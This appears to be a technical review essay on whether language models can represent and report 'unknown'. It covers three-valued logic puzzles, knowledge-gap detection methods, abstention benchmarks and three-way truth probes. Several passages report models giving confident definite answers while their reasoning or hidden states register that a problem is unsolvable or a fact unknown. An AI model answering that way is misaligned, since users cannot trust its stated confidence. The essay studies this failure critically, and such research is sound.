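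The experiment used 204 FOLIO puzzles in formal notation, where adding "not" is unambiguous, and called for labels without written reasoning. The next table compares puzzles whose premises leave the answer open with puzzles whose premises settle it. The row for Ling and colleagues uses their own FOLIO and FLD questions, including an extra 600 whose correct answer was "unknown".

| Models and method | "Unknown" on open puzzles | "Unknown" on settled puzzles |
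|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, three models | 85.1% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.2, single question | 88.4% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.2, claim and negation | 88.4% | 36.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, single question | 81.2% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, claim and negation | 69.6% | 53.3% |

Claude answered "unknown" almost as often when the premises settled the answer as when they left it open, even though the prompt told it not to use the label for uncertainty about its own reasoning. Prompts that let it reason in writing might give a different result. With the paired method, Claude distinguished settled puzzles from open ones better, but it also gave definite answers to 21 open puzzles instead of 13. With the same method, GPT-5.2 became more accurate on the settled puzzles without losing accuracy on the open ones.

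Even with the better rates, a single "unknown" is hard to interpret because its reliability depends on how many puzzles are open. With the rates from Ling and colleagues, about 71% of "unknown" answers would be right if half of all puzzles were open, but only about 22% if one in ten were.

A model can also satisfy the negation rule without knowing anything, by always answering "unknown". A violation shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but consistent answers don't show which kind of "unknown" the model meant. On factual questions, "unknown" can have a third meaning, that nobody knows the answer.

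### Do different methods find the same gaps?

Adding a third option is one way to look for missing knowledge. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on multiple-choice questions, including MMLU exam questions that depend largely on recall. One method adds "None of the above" and counts that choice as a knowledge gap. The others use the probability of the answer, a confidence figure generated by the model, a classifier trained on hidden states, the model's evaluation of its own answer, and its reply when asked whether it needs more information.

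Each method sorts questions into those the model knows and those it doesn't. With Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, the stated-confidence and "None of the above" methods agreed on only 7% of questions. With the same model on MMLU, they agreed on 54%.

The 7% agreement mainly reflects how many questions each method rejects, even though it looks worse than chance. If one method rejects 98% of questions and an unrelated one rejects 5%, they will both reject about 5% and both accept about 2%, so they agree on 7%. Zhao and colleagues trace the low figures to such differences in rejection rates. Several methods set a cutoff using a separate batch of questions, and some of these cutoffs led them to reject nearly everything. Two methods could therefore rank the questions similarly but rarely agree because their cutoffs are very different.

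Even a single method did not always find the same gaps. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the answer options on MMLU, the "None of the above" method gave the same verdict on 93% of questions for Mistral-7B. But it rejected few questions overall, and of those it rejected under at least one order, it rejected only 25% under both. The figure was also 25% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 16% for OLMo-2-7B. Overall agreement can therefore be high even when most of the supposed gaps change with the order of the options.

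A model can choose "none of the above" when it is confident that every listed answer is wrong, so that option isn't quite the same as "unknown". Still, these results make it risky to identify obscure facts with one method and one prompt. The problem persisted in larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, the model's assessment of its own answer agreed with each of the other methods on only 52–55% of questions.

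### A third truth value when nothing is missing

To use "unknown" correctly, a model must be able to treat a sentence as not true without treating it as false. *Neither True nor False* tests this ability separately from missing knowledge. It uses sentences such as "The patients improved" in cases where only some of them did. The prompt supplies all the facts, so the third option is "neither" instead of "unknown".

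Seven open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged 100 such scenarios. On average, they answered "neither" to both the sentence and its negation in 5% of scenarios, with individual models ranging from 0% to 15%. Four models most often called both sentences false: Mistral in 63% of scenarios, Qwen2.5 in 58%, Llama-3.1 in 54% and GLM-4 in 51%. The same models were almost always right about sentences with "all" or "not all", and about groups in which everyone or no one had improved, so they could read the numbers and handle "not".

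In 92% of their explanations for calling the plain sentence false, the models restated it as a claim about all members of the group. They correctly judged that this claim wasn't true and then treated it as false. A model can therefore give a pair of "false" answers even when it has every relevant fact.

Stating the rule in the prompt did not reliably help. With the rule, Yi-1.5 answered "neither" to both sentences in 56% of scenarios, up from 1%, but Llama-3.1 called both false in 99%, up from 54%. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average rate of correct pairs from 5% to 1%, while listing the group members one by one raised it to 14%. These are small, older models, and the study tested no frontier model.

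### Following a stated meaning of "not"

The negation study by Bao and colleagues covers newer and larger models. In some prompts they left the meaning of "not" open, and in others they stated the intended reading and checked whether models followed it. Again, the prompts contained all the rules, so the models didn't have to recall any facts.

Two rules show how the readings differ. The guard is on duty if the dog is not loose, and the dog is loose if the guard is not on duty. Is the guard on duty?

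There are two consistent situations, one with the guard on duty and one with the dog loose. The guard is on duty in only one of them, so a "some" reading gives "yes" and an "every" reading gives "no". The three-valued reading leaves the answer undefined because neither statement has support outside the loop. The closed-world reading never reaches a result because each proof attempt depends on the other.

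Bao and colleagues built 120 larger rule sets and calculated the right answers with logic software. The last row shows the score a program would get by always answering "cannot be determined".

| Model | Closed-world | Three-valued | "Some" | "Every" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 81% | 100% | 98% |
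| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 59% | 74% | 72% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 43% | 31% | 72% | 64% |
| Llama3-8B | 31% | 36% | 62% | 67% |
| Always "cannot be determined" | 75% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

None of the three open-weight models beat the fixed answer on the closed-world or three-valued reading. Qwen correctly answered "cannot be determined" on 91% of the undefined items, but under the three-valued reading, its overall score of 74% means it was right on fewer than half of the items with a definite answer. Much of its success on undefined items may therefore come from overusing "cannot be determined."

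Llama3 gave a definite "yes" or "no" to 74% of the undefined items, and DeepSeek-R1 did so for 71%. DeepSeek-R1's figure overstates its reasoning failures, because about 80% of its written solutions to these items reached "undefined" at some point. Many of those solutions then ended with a different answer or didn't give "undefined" in the required form. o4-mini made a similar mistake on the three-valued reading when it identified the loop as undefined but then treated the statement as false.

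Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no errors on this set. The rule sets were synthetic and all the same size, so these scores don't guarantee the same accuracy on real regulations. Still, when such models answer "no" to both halves of an obscure claim pair, the scores make it unlikely that the cause is an inability to handle a third truth value. But a rule set shows the model exactly what is missing, whereas with an obscure fact the model has to detect that its own weights contain no answer.

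## Do models distinguish facts they have not learned from questions nobody has answered?

A model that has never learned who founded a small village should reply "I don't know" when asked. If asked whether P equals NP, it should reply "nobody knows", which is itself a fact. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Textbooks and encyclopedias repeatedly state that nobody has settled whether the two are the same, so a model can learn this in training just as it learns that Riga is in Latvia. It may therefore have learned a great deal about an open conjecture, including that it is open, and nothing about the village.

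Models from 2024 already recognised many questions that have no known answer. It is less clear whether they can tell these apart from questions whose answers they have not learned, because most experiments count "I don't know" and "nobody knows" as the same reply.

### Leaning one way on an open question

Most computer scientists expect that P and NP differ, and a model trained on their writing will probably favor the same answer. Suppose it scores −3.3 on "P equals NP" and 2.7 on "P does not equal NP". Then $k = -3.0$ and $b = -0.3$, so the model answers "no" to the claim and "yes" to its negation. It would give the same pair of answers for a claim it had learned was false.

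The lean in this example comes from $k$, the part of the score that depends on the claim, rather than from a default. It still isn't knowledge of the answer, because experts can strongly favor one answer without a proof. Testing whether the model has learned that the question is open requires asking it separately whether the question has been resolved.

| Item | Claim and negation | "Does anyone know the answer?" |
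|---|---|---|
| Known fact | split | yes |
| Obscure fact | usually the default, twice | probably yes |
| Unresolved question with a favoured side | split | no |
| Unresolved question with no favoured side | the default, twice | no |

A model that tends to answer "no" would get the last column right for P versus NP even if it had learned nothing about the problem. Testing whether it has learned that the problem is open therefore requires a separate pair of claims, such as "Somebody has settled whether P equals NP" and "Nobody has settled whether P equals NP". A model that has learned this should answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second.

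Even then, the model's own lean may affect its answer about what other people know. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave ten models sentences in which a named speaker calls a statement "likely" or "doubtful", and asked how probable the speaker thought it was. Seven models interpreted these words much as people do. But the models' estimates also depended on whether the statement was true, much more than people's did. If current models still do this, one that strongly favours P ≠ NP might overstate how settled the question is.

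### Questions that somebody answers after training ends

If a mathematician proves a conjecture a month after a model's training data ends, the model will still describe the conjecture as unproved. It learned this from data written when that was true, and it may be very confident about it. The proof is now an obscure fact, but the model has outdated information about the conjecture, whereas it simply lacks information about the village.

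Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove a theorem that fits this case well. Take a question $q$ that has an answer in world A but not in world B. They call a model honest if it gives the correct answer in A, and abstains in B, with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. A model that sees only the question has the same probabilities in both worlds, so it would need

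$$P(\text{correct answer} \mid q) + P(\text{abstain} \mid q) \geq 2(1-\varepsilon)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the right side is greater than one, which is impossible.

Their own example asks what a Dr Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study, which may or may not exist. The theorem is less convincing there because it changes the world while keeping the model fixed. If the study existed, the training text would probably mention it, and the model would have different weights. But a proof of a conjecture that appears after training doesn't change the training text, so the model can't tell whether the proof exists. It can search the web, or give a dated reply such as "this was open in early 2026", which is accurate either way. The theorem doesn't cover such replies.

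### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more information would remove it, and aleatoric if it would remain however much the model learned. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the Swedish lake Vänern. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model that is uncertain about it lacks a fact. "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, so even a perfect model would be uncertain which comes next.

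To label such cases automatically, Ahdritz and colleagues ran the same text through a small model and a much larger one, such as LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B. Where the small model was uncertain about the next token, they labeled its uncertainty reducible if the large model was almost certain and irreducible if the large model was uncertain too. They then trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the small model's hidden states alone.

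The probe's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random token from one group above a random token from the other, so guessing gives 0.5. On new Wikipedia articles, the probe reached 0.93. A rule based on the small model's uncertainty reached only 0.54, because the tokens were chosen so that this uncertainty was about the same. The same probe reached between 0.79 and 0.88 on code, parliamentary debates and posts from question-and-answer sites. These figures leave out tokens on which the large model was only moderately certain. With those included, accuracy on Wikipedia fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

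Ahdritz and colleagues also tested a second method, which needed no probe. They put one of the small model's own guesses into the prompt, as if it came from another document, and then repeated the original text. They expected the model to adopt the guess if it lacked a fact, and to ignore it if many continuations were equally good. This method gave AUCs of about 0.7 for LLaMA 7B, but was barely better than chance for the Pythia models.

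Work by Ahdritz and colleagues suggests that a small model's hidden states contain information about which gaps in its knowledge a larger model could fill. That information doesn't identify which questions nobody has answered. If neither model can name a village's founder, the method labels the uncertainty irreducible, even though a local archive may hold the answer. The researchers acknowledge that gaps in the large model's knowledge distort the labels in this way.

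Open questions cause the opposite problem. After "Whether P equals NP is still", a model can assign nearly all its probability to words like "unknown" or "open". Its uncertainty about the next word is low because so many people have written that the answer is unknown.

Hardly anyone writes that the founder of a particular village is unknown to most people, so a model that imitates its training text has no pattern to follow for admitting ignorance of obscure facts. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports a similar result for small models that had no training from human feedback, including GPT-2. Text on unfamiliar topics was harder for these models to predict, but they did not use phrases such as "not sure" or "unknown" significantly more often when asked about those topics. The paper concludes that patterns in the training text entirely determine how often a model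 expresses uncertainty. A test with 30 English questions and 10 Japanese ones is too small to support that claim, but it is plausible that the training text has an influence.

Whether uncertainty is "reducible" also depends on what counts as more information. For the village, more training text or a web search could be enough. For P versus NP, somebody has to produce a proof, although the answer is already fixed. For the weather in Paris in 2030, people mostly have to wait until then.

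### Invented items and future events in the same test

Mason and Anand also tested four open-weight models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100 knowable and 100 unknowable questions. The models answered freely and could abstain. Most of the "unknowable" questions are not unresolved in the sense used here.

| "Unknowable" questions | Number |
|---|---|
| Invented people and papers | 25 |
| Invented historical events | 25 |
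| Invented citations | 25 |
| Future, private or impossible matters | 25 |

For an invented treaty, the best reply is that no such treaty seems to exist. That is neither "I don't know" nor "nobody knows".

The models tended to report more confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones, with AUCs of 0.28 to 0.36. Mason and Anand write that confidence was highest for plausible inventions, while models expressed more uncertainty about private and future matters. This would fit the idea that models use a question's subject to recognise that it is unanswerable, but the evidence comes from only 25 questions.

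They also tried to separate the two sets of 100 by entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. This gave an AUC of 0.757 across the four models. Because three quarters of the unknowable questions are inventions, the figure says little about the rest. An AUC of 0.84 on the inventions and 0.5, pure chance, on the other 25 questions would give the same total:

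$$0.75 \times 0.843 + 0.25 \times 0.5 \approx 0.757$$

The paper's descriptions of this result also conflict, since one figure caption gives made-up answers high entropy and another gives them low entropy.

### Abstaining when the answer is unknown

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively, and groups them by the reason, such as a false premise or a missing detail. One group, "Answer Unknown", contains questions that have no documented, commonly agreed answer and would stay unanswerable even with more context. Another, "Stale", covers questions whose answers may have changed since training.

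Kirichenko and colleagues found that leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1, handled only one group of questions well, "Answer Unknown". On Known Unknowns, a set of questions about future events and unsolved problems, some models abstained almost every time they should have. This would be expected if models learn which questions are open as they learn other facts. The results don't show that models distinguish open questions from facts they have not learned, because the researchers counted any expression of uncertainty as abstention and had no separate group for obscure facts.

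The "Stale" questions came from FreshQA, a regularly updated set of questions about current affairs. Kirichenko and colleagues compared its versions from October and December 2024 and marked a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed in between. Models that answered more of the other questions correctly tended to abstain less often on the ones marked unanswerable. Perhaps a model that knows the old answer better is more likely to give it, since nothing in its weights marks the answer as out of date.

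Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. That average covers all the datasets, so it doesn't measure the drop on questions with unknown answers. Much of the drop may come from problems with missing details, which the reasoning models often made up.

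The reasoning often expressed uncertainty, but the final answer was still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a maths problem is unsolvable but still fail to abstain. In both cases, the failure seems to come at least partly from not reporting a problem the model has recognised. The two reasoning models in the comparison are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

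### Unpredictable questions and frontier models

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026), a newer preprint by an independent researcher, tested 12 frontier models on questions such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could make a prediction with a probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that the outcome was unpredictable. Some prompts included market data that was almost useless for predicting the price.

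| What the prompt contained | Share of replies with a prediction |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| Two past prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different share | 3.5% |
| A full panel, and an instruction to judge first whether the answer is knowable | 10.2% |

When the models had to classify the question first, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time and then made a prediction in only 0.4% of those cases. So they could recognise the question as open, but often didn't apply that classification unless prompted to. In a separate test with stocks and cryptocurrencies, a panel of invented numbers had about the same effect as a real one.

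Aggarwal treats every prediction as a failure, which seems too strict. With the full panel, only 7.5% of replies gave a probability at least 15 percentage points from 50%. Putting the chance of a rise at 55% is not a claim to know the outcome, and many people would consider it a sensible reply to an unresolved question.

The predictions show again that a lean can come from the content of the prompt rather than from a default. Different models agreed 90% of the time on whether a given share would rise or fall, mostly because they followed recent price movements. But their probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 for always answering 50%. So $k$ can be well away from zero even when the evidence behind it has no predictive value.

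The models also varied widely in how often they made predictions. In further tests on cryptocurrencies, sport and weather, two OpenAI models made a prediction every time they saw a full panel, Claude Opus 4.8 did so 86% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. All 12 models almost always answered control questions whose answers they could read from the panel. These controls show that the models could use the data, but they don't test obscure facts, because the prompt contained everything needed to answer.

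### Does the wording give the answer away?

In Aggarwal's tests on cryptocurrencies, sport and weather, every unpredictable question contained the word "will" and none of the answerable ones did. A program that declined every question containing "will" would score perfectly without understanding anything about the future. Aggarwal pointed this out and built another set in which the answerable questions were also about the future and contained "will". A 3-billion-parameter model that Aggarwal had trained to decline unpredictable questions still separated the two groups. This makes it less likely that the trained model relied on the word "will", but doesn't rule that out for the 12 frontier models.

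Two earlier, widely used datasets have a similar problem. SelfAware (2023) includes questions such as "Did we invent math or discover it?", and Known-Unknowns (KUQ) includes unsolved problems, future events and controversies. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on word frequencies alone. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.94 in both datasets, and about 0.9 when trained on one and tested on the other.

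Both datasets combine answerable questions from existing quiz-like collections with unanswerable ones written separately, so the two groups differ in style. A model can do well by detecting that a question sounds philosophical or speculative. Because both datasets allow this shortcut, good results on one don't corroborate good results on the other. But after removing what word frequencies could predict, Kamiński and colleagues found that hidden states still separated the groups, so wording probably isn't the whole explanation.

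AbstentionBench includes questions from KUQ, so some of the good results on unknown answers may also reflect the style of the questions. The Tülu 3 models were trained on data from the training set of CoCoNot, another dataset in AbstentionBench, so they may have learned what such questions look like.

Nobody seems to have measured how much phrases such as "has it been proved" or "conjecture" reveal about whether a question has a known answer. A fair test would use the same wording for both kinds of question, as in these examples.

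| Wording | Somebody knows the answer | Nobody knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Will" | Will 2032 be a leap year? | Will it rain in Paris on 1 January 2030? |
| "Conjecture" | Is the Poincaré conjecture true? | Is the conjecture that P differs from NP true? |
| Past tense | Did Oasis play their first gig at the Boardwalk? | Did an even number of people cross London Bridge on 3 May 1850? |

The Poincaré conjecture kept its name after Grigori Perelman proved it, so a model that relies on the word "conjecture" would wrongly call it open. The question about London Bridge has a definite answer that nobody recorded. The question's grammar doesn't show this, so a model has to infer that no one would have counted.

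Unsolved questions posted online are another possible source, because people wrote them as ordinary requests for help. *UQ* (2025) collects such questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. It warns that some may be unsolved only because they have received little attention, and that a model with web search might quickly answer them. An unanswered post is therefore less certain to be an open question than a famous conjecture is.

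Ling and colleagues found that models attributed almost all their "unknown" answers on solvable puzzles to the question, so a single "unknown" option would not reveal whether a model recognises its own ignorance. A better test would offer "I don't know" and "nobody knows" as separate choices, in varying order, for obscure facts and unresolved questions with matched wording. It should also include conjectures settled after the model's training data ended. A model that relies on what it has learned about a question's status should wrongly choose "nobody knows" for these.

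## Can a probe for truth register that a fact is unknown?

A probe reads hidden states directly, so its output doesn't depend on which answers a prompt allows. But most truth probes have only two outputs, "true" and "false", so they force a statement about Staakess into one of two categories, as a yes/no question does. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained probes with a third class, and these recognise invented items very well. It is less clear whether they detect missing knowledge or only unfamiliar names.

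### One line for every statement

A linear probe $g(h) = h \cdot \theta + \beta$ reduces the thousands of numbers in a hidden state $h$ to one. It can't detect anything in the hidden state that doesn't change that number.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. True statements cluster around (2, 0), false ones around (−2, 0), and statements the network has no stored information about around (1, 5). A probe trained on the true and false statements will use only the first number, because the second doesn't separate them. It will give the unknown statements a score of about 1 and classify them as true, although they lie far from every true statement. If the unknown cluster were at (0, 5) instead, its statements would fall on the probe's boundary, along with statements for which the network has weak evidence on both sides. A score near zero therefore can't distinguish hypothesis A (no separate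 representation of missing knowledge) from hypothesis C (a distinct one).

Early work concentrated on finding a single direction. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark concluded from visualisations, probes and interventions that large enough models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. Their probe takes the average hidden state of the true statements and subtracts the average of the false ones:

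$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues (2024) added a second direction that represents whether a sentence contains a negation. This helps the probe handle negated statements, but the probe still classifies every statement as true or false.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a truth direction without using any labels. Their method, which they presented in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, is called contrast-consistent search. It needs only claim pairs. The probe assigns a probability of being true to each half of a pair, and training minimises the loss

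$$L = \big(p(\text{claim}) - (1 - p(\text{negation}))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(\text{claim}),\, p(\text{negation})\big)^2$$

The first term measures consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by assigning 0.5 to everything. The second term prevents this by rewarding confidence, because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

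| $p(\text{claim})$ | $p(\text{negation})$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When the model doesn't know a fact, giving both halves a probability of 0.5 would be reasonable, but the loss penalizes it. Even a probe that can't tell the two halves apart gets a lower loss by giving both a probability of 0.4.

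A trained probe can still output 0.5 for a new statement, but the penalty affects which direction training selects. Suppose the training set contains 50 pairs about known facts and 50 about obscure ones. A direction that follows the model's knowledge could reach a loss of 0 on the known facts and 0.25 on the obscure ones, for an average of 0.125. A direction that marks whether the claim mentions a European country, with the sign reversed in negated sentences, could reach 0 on all 100 pairs. If the hidden states contain such a direction, training will favor it.

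Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved the general version of this objection in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. A probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes/no property of the question, as long as its output flips between the two halves of the pair. When the researchers added one of two random words to each prompt, the method tended to learn which word they had added instead of the answer.

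### Defining a third class

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad start from how much support a claim $\phi$ and its negation $\neg\phi$ have in the model's internal knowledge $K$:

- The claim is true for the model if $P(\phi \mid K) \geq \zeta$.
- It is false if $P(\neg\phi \mid K) \geq \xi$.
- It is neither if both probabilities fall below their thresholds.

The probabilities of answering "yes" in the earlier examples can serve as a rough measure of this support. With both thresholds at 0.8, "Riga is in Latvia" counts as true, because the claim gets 0.88 and its negation 0.05. The claim about the village founder gets 0.25 and its negation 0.18, so it counts as neither true nor false.

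"Neither" in this sense means only that support is missing. A network could meet this definition without having a special pattern for "neither", as hypothesis A assumes. Whether such a pattern exists is an empirical question. The thresholds don't help answer it because they only define the classes, which the probe learns from labelled examples.

Those examples come from three datasets of simple statements, each in a plain and a negated form.

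| Dataset | Statements | Real example | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 7,252 | The city of Mâcon is located in France. | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical Indications | 6,903 | PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors. | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word Definitions | 8,500 | Corsage is a synonym of a nosegay. | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

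A program generated fictional names by recombining short letter sequences from real ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then removed any that appeared in reference databases or a Google search. This left 219 of the 500 city names and 138 of the 250 country names.

### Training and combining three probes

Many earlier probes used only the hidden state of the last token. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use all of them, because "The city of Riga is in" is neither true nor false until "Latvia" follows. Their method has three steps:

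1. A first classifier treats each statement as a bag of tokens. It learns from the assumption that at least one token in a positive bag carries the signal, without being told which one.
2. This classifier scores the tokens. The highest-scoring ones become positive examples, provided that they belong to the part that settles the statement, such as "Latvia".
3. An ordinary linear classifier learns to separate these tokens from all the others.

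They carry out this procedure three times, once each to separate true, false and invented statements from the rest. Each probe $k$ gives a score $g_k$, which they rescale to $z_k = \alpha_k g_k + \beta_k$. Softmax turns these rescaled scores into probabilities $p_k$. If the rescaled scores are 2.0 for true, 0.5 for false and −1.0 for invented, the probabilities are about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04.

The last stage, conformal prediction, uses a separate set of labelled statements to decide which labels are plausible. For each label $y$, it computes how poorly that label fits:

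$$\frac{1 - \left(p_y - \max_{i \neq y} p_i\right)}{2}$$

In the example, the misfit is 0.19 for true, 0.81 for false and 0.87 for neither. The method drops a label if fewer than about 10% of the calibration statements have a correct label that fits as badly. The remaining labels form the prediction set. If the set contains exactly one label, the probe returns it. Otherwise, the probe abstains.

The probe abstains when it can't classify the hidden state, and returns "neither" when the hidden state resembles those of the invented statements. If new statements come from the same mix as the calibration statements, the method guarantees that the prediction set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average, but it doesn't guarantee this for each class separately.

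### How well the three-way probe works

The study covers 16 open-weight models and summarises each probe's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. The table shows the average coefficient over the models when the probe cannot abstain. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated score of a program that recognises every invented statement but guesses at random whether the rest are true or false, assuming the test sets have the same mix of statements as the full datasets.

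| Tested on | Trained on cities | Trained on medicines | Trained on words | Recognises only invented statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Medicines | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Words | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

A score of 0.96 is possible only if the probe separates all three classes well. Results on new subjects are more mixed. Probes trained on medicines or words work well on cities, so they must have learned something general about truth. But the probe trained on cities scores only 0.63 on words, not far above what it could get by recognising invented words alone. When the probes could abstain and were scored only on the remaining statements, the average score on new subjects rose from 0.63 to 0.82 for probes trained on cities, from 0.76 to 0.88 for medicines and from 0.81 to 0.86 for words. Without abstention, the average score on new subjects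 was 0.77 in chat models and 0.68 in base models.

For comparison, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad asked the models directly, using a multiple-choice prompt that included options for "neither". The models tended to overuse one label. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct chose "false" too often, much as the smaller Qwen model in Song and colleagues' experiment leaned towards "no". Small changes to the instructions sometimes changed the scores considerably, and the base versions of Gemma and Mistral did no better than chance on statements about cities. The hidden states therefore contained information that the models' answers to these prompts did not reflect.

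Two-way probes also did poorly. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a "neither" option by applying conformal prediction to the true and false classes and counting a statement as "neither" if it didn't fit exactly one of them. On Llama-3-8B, the mean-difference probe separated true cities from false ones well, but most invented statements fell in its high-confidence regions. A direction chosen without any invented statements can place them almost anywhere, as in the example with two numbers, so this result may not contradict hypothesis A, even though the hypothesis predicts that unknown claims gather near the boundary.

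The three-way probes have an advantage in this comparison because only they were trained on invented statements. A simpler three-way probe using only the last token did about as well as the full method on that token, but it transferred less well and lost accuracy when applied to whole sentences. Most of the improvement over two-way probes on familiar subjects therefore seems to come from adding the third class.

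### Are true and false opposites?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the directions for "true" and "false" are less opposed than they would be if truth and falsehood lay on one axis, which would give them a cosine similarity of −1. The directions' effective rank averaged 1.93, where 1 means that the two lie on one line and 2 means that they are perpendicular and equal in length. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models represent truth and falsehood asymmetrically.

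The training method could produce this result even if true and false were symmetrical. The probe for "true" has to separate true statements from both false and invented ones, so its direction points away from both groups. If the three classes sat at the corners of an equilateral triangle, true and false would be symmetrical, but their directions would be 120° apart, with a cosine of −0.5. Two directions of equal length at that angle have an effective rank of about 1.93 by the usual formula. The reported value therefore supports a representation with more than one dimension, but it doesn't show that the network treats true and false differently.

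### Pushing the hidden state towards "true"

To test whether the network uses these directions, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad intervened just before the decisive word. After "The city of Riga is in", they added or subtracted a multiple of the truth direction and measured how the log-probability of "Latvia" changed. They did the same for a random continuation of equal length, since an intervention might simply make all words more or less likely. The effect specific to the right answer is

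$$\beta_3 = (\Delta^{+}_{\text{correct}} - \Delta^{-}_{\text{correct}}) - (\Delta^{+}_{\text{random}} - \Delta^{-}_{\text{random}})$$

If adding the direction raises the correct word by 0.6 and subtracting it lowers that word by 0.4, while the random word moves by 0.1 each way, then $\beta_3 = 1.0 - 0.2 = 0.8$.

The study tested 48 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives results for the stronger push, which was three standard deviations of the probe's scores. The normalised effect is the size of $\beta_3$ relative to the unexplained variation.

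| Probe that supplied the direction | Significant effect | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 24 of 48 | 0.16 |
| Three-way, last token only | 34 of 48 | 0.33 |
| Truth and negation directions (Bürger and colleagues) | 40 of 48 | 0.41 |
| Three-way, all tokens | 41 of 48 | 0.44 |

The truth direction thus affects the output in most cases. But both measures ignore the sign of $\beta_3$, so they would also count cases where pushing towards "true" made the correct word less likely. The direction from Bürger and colleagues had nearly as large an effect, although its probe classified statements much less reliably, so a direction can influence the output without being a good guide to what the model has learned.

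### Missing knowledge or strange names?

The third class may detect odd names instead of unknown facts. Every invented statement about a city ends in a country that doesn't exist. There are only about 200 real countries, so a probe could recognise these statements from whether the last word is a country the model knows. The second training step also directs the probe to that part of the sentence.

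Unfamiliar names are also easy to detect from the model's predictions. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that models assigned to the key names in the city statements. For the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability per token was 0.24 in true statements, 0.17 in statements from fiction and 0.02 in invented ones. A probe that registered only how improbable the text was could separate many of the invented statements from the rest.

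A model that doesn't recognise a name lacks knowledge about its bearer, but it can also lack facts about things whose names it recognises. It may know both Oasis and the Boardwalk club and still be unable to recall that the band played its first gig there. The training data for the three-way probe label such a fact "true", whether or not the model knows it. For example, some of the 3-billion-parameter models probably don't know what PR-104 treats. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise earlier work for assuming that human labels match a model's knowledge, but they make the same assumption in their own true and false classes. The probe therefore never learns from an obscure fact labelled "neither".

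Dies and colleagues tested the role of names by changing the labels. In each of 21 models, they first trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. They then relabelled one group of the other statements as "true", retrained the probe, and checked how it classified held-out statements that were actually true. If the relabelled group lies in a region that matters for telling truth from falsehood, the probe's boundary should move and it should misclassify some of these true statements.

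They used two sets of invented names, one with letter patterns like those of the real names and the other like those of names from fiction. Fictional statements, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", provided names that models had probably seen. Random vectors with the same average and spread as real hidden states served as a control. In the table, "lost" is the share of real truths that the first probe accepted and the retrained one rejected, and "gained" is the share that the first probe rejected and the retrained one accepted. Both are calculated from totals over all models.

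| Relabelled as "true" | Cities lost | Medicines lost | Words lost | Cities gained | Medicines gained | Words gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, spelled like real names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% | 63% | 52% | 60% |
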